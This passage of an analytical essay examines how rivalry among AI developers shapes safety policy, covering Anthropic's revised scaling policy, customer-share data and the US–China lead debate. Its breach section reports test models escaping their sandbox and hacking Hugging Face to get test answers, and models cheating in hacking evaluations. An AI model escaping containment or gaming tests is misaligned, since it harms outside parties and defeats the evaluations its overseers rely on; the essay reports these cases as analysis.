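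Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

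Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the July 2026 version, its promises about competitors cover three situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
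- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will match or exceed their precautions and delay if necessary.
- A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. It will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as highly capable here if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. The first two promises therefore apply only once AI can largely build its own successors.

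Anthropic's two promises to delay also leave out the hardest case, in which Anthropic and two competitors all have highly capable models and one of the competitors is reckless. Neither promise then requires Anthropic to delay, because it is not in the lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing even in situations its promises do not cover. A follower's open release could also free Anthropic from the promise that applies when it is in the lead, because a company whose lead is only a few months can rarely be sure that nobody will soon catch up.

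Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Outsiders who relied on a promise that Anthropic would have dropped under pressure were worse off than they knew.

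The new policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to rely on the argument without disclosing it. The company has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and acknowledge when the absolute risk is significant, even if its own contribution is small. If the small size of that contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

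By Anthropic's own account, then, rivalry changed the policy, though no competitor had yet forced the change. Anthropic wrote in February, and again in July, that no careful developer had so far paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, but that this looked likely enough to prepare for. Evidently, a company can weaken a promise because it expects others to be careless, even if none of them has been yet.

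Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies. He told Axios that they spent years stalling regulation that would have bound all of them, and so created the race they now use as an excuse. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* also reports that Anthropic kept a commitment at about the same time, refusing to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk.

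Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use. OpenAI won this business because Anthropic had refused it on safety grounds. The refusal also attracted customers to Anthropic, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. But a few days of downloads may be worth much less than a defence contract, and some of the new users were probably just curious.

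Competition can also shorten safety tests without any change to a written policy. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, which evaluates models for others. He says in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* that outside evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before its release, but now sometimes get only five days because companies are racing to launch. This is one person's account, and he has an interest in longer tests.

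### The Hugging Face breach

An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some idea of whether a leader's failures help its rivals. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on hacking tasks, with the usual filters turned off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

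OpenAI's own test set off the attack, so no rival provoked it. No criminal asked the models to carry it out either, so it is weak evidence of how customers react when someone induces a model to cause harm. Z.ai got some publicity from the attack but did nothing to cause it.

In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some of the training for its latest models for two weeks. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October after internal safety tests. A company that cared only about staying ahead would probably have taken neither step. But OpenAI had just attacked another company by accident, and a US senator had opened an investigation, so it also had reason to fear the consequences of a second accident.

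Competitors probably did not look much safer by comparison. On the same day as OpenAI's admission, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Xbow, which sells automated security tests, said that one of its own agents had broken into a system and stolen login details in a laboratory test seven months earlier. These reports fit Choi and colleagues' assumption that a failure in one AI system is evidence about the others.

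A rival can exploit a safety incident only if it learns of it. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents, but Arnold and Llerena think the laws arguably did not cover this incident. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

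Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. A competitor that kept quiet about a similar accident could look safer than OpenAI. OpenAI may have had less choice than usual about disclosing its accident, because the victim had already gone public.

### Whether customers left

Ramp, an American company that manages business expenses, publishes the share of businesses on its platform that pay each developer. The table uses Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) for June, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* for July and August, and *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* for September. The October figures are from Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

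| Month in 2026 | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

*The July figures follow from the monthly changes that Ramp gave for August.*

OpenAI did not lose business customers after the breach. Its share rose slightly in July and August and by about a point in September. On 24 August, a month after OpenAI's admission, Kitson's article was headlined *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026). Anthropic was ahead throughout, but the breach cannot be the reason for its lead because it had already overtaken OpenAI in April (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026).

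The measure could miss a lot because many businesses pay several developers, and one that moved most of its work from OpenAI to Anthropic would still count as a customer of both. Ramp also revises its figures. The rise it reported for OpenAI in September implies an August share of about 39.5%, slightly lower than first published, so a change of a few tenths of a percentage point means little.

Spending should show more of any shift between the two companies, but it suggests the same conclusion. Anthropic's income from tokens on Ramp fell by 13% in September, while OpenAI was gaining customers. Both companies had recently cut their prices. Ramp's index of the average price of a million tokens had fallen by 41% from its March peak, to $0.68, and many firms were making cheaper models the default for their staff. Price seems to have mattered more to these customers than the breach did.

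Only October looks at all like a month in which OpenAI lost customers because of its caution. GPT-6.1 Astra should have come out that month, and Anthropic gained a full point while OpenAI stayed level. But one month is very weak evidence, and a company can gain a point for many other reasons.

Open-weight models did not visibly benefit either. Ramp tracks them through platforms that give businesses access to many models, open and closed. The share of AI-buying businesses that used such a platform rose at about the same pace before and after the breach, from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.4% in August. In June, 96.4% of those businesses also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Kimi K3 came out in the same month as the breach, so even a sudden jump could have come from either.

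OpenAI's customers had little reason to leave, because the models they could buy had stronger safeguards than the ones in its test, and the break-in had harmed no customers. Attackers' use of Claude to do harm seems to have had just as little effect on Anthropic. Its share on Ramp rose from 16.6% in October 2025 to 44.8% a year later, although it disclosed the GTG-1002 attacks in November 2025. The share might have risen further without the news, but customers did not leave Claude in large numbers.

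Investors became warier of OpenAI. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Freedom Bunker, the company was struggling in late November to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. Anthropic had just gone public at $1.5 trillion. The two companies' finances are a simpler explanation than safety. OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5 billion, compared with $567 million for Anthropic. One investor in both companies called OpenAI "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO", which suggests that OpenAI was losing a contest for capital.

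### How far democracies can afford to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in favour of slowing AI development to leave more time for safety. He argued that if democracies slow down by more than American companies' lead over developers linked to the Chinese Communist Party, those developers will overtake them. He therefore wanted to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible".

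Some arithmetic shows what this would allow. If Chinese developers keep their present speed and American ones go slower, the lead lasts for

**lead ÷ (1 − American speed as a share of Chinese speed)**

American companies with a six-month lead could stop completely for six months, or work at three-quarters of the Chinese speed for two years, without falling behind. With a three-month lead, they could work at that slower pace for only one year. An open release that shortened the lead by a month would take four months off the time they could spend at that pace.

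This may be too pessimistic. Chinese developers who learn from American models would probably slow down if the Americans did, because they would have less to copy. They could overtake the Americans only through their own research. If they copy as much as Anthropic says, Anthropic has more time.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, replied in ChinaTalk that Amodei's rule sets no limit on how large the lead must be. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that the United States needed to be further ahead before it would be comfortable slowing down, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far. Benchmarks had shown Chinese models consistently behind for a year, but people still described China as catching up or about to win.

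Qian thinks that this fear rests on Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier:

- **Talent.** A few well-known researchers have gone back to China, but of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry consumes almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot make up for missing chips.
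- **Data.** Developers in both countries train on much the same internet, and only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese.

If she is right, politicians can always find another Chinese advantage to worry about, and "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against any slowdown. One way to get further ahead is to develop American AI faster, which Amodei wanted to avoid. His other measures, tighter chip controls and action against distillation, do not have this problem, although they also protect Anthropic's sales.

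Qian's reply does not refute Amodei's rule, because a country that slows down by more than its lead will eventually fall behind a rival that does not slow down, even if people make mistakes about electricity. But the rule cannot guide decisions without specifying how large a lead is enough, and Amodei, as Qian quotes him, asks only for the largest possible one. Anthropic's promise to delay has the same weakness, because it depends on a "significant lead" that the policy does not define.

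### Promises to match a rival

Competitors have sometimes followed each other in becoming more cautious. In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. At the end of September, leading American developers signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and neither it nor the commitments on evaluators require any developer to slow down.

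OpenAI and Anthropic worked together on a safety evaluation in 2025. Williams and colleagues point out that such work could help companies compare their models properly, which is where the clauses about competitors are weakest. Better comparisons could lead companies to either strengthen or weaken their safeguards. If evaluators found that OpenAI had the better safeguards, Anthropic might have to match them under its policy. But if they found that a competitor's safeguards were worse than OpenAI's, OpenAI would have the confirmation it needs before it can lower its own.

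Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors also depends on every developer of a highly capable model being careful, including any in China. Of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025, only one, Shanghai AI Lab, was in China. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published one.
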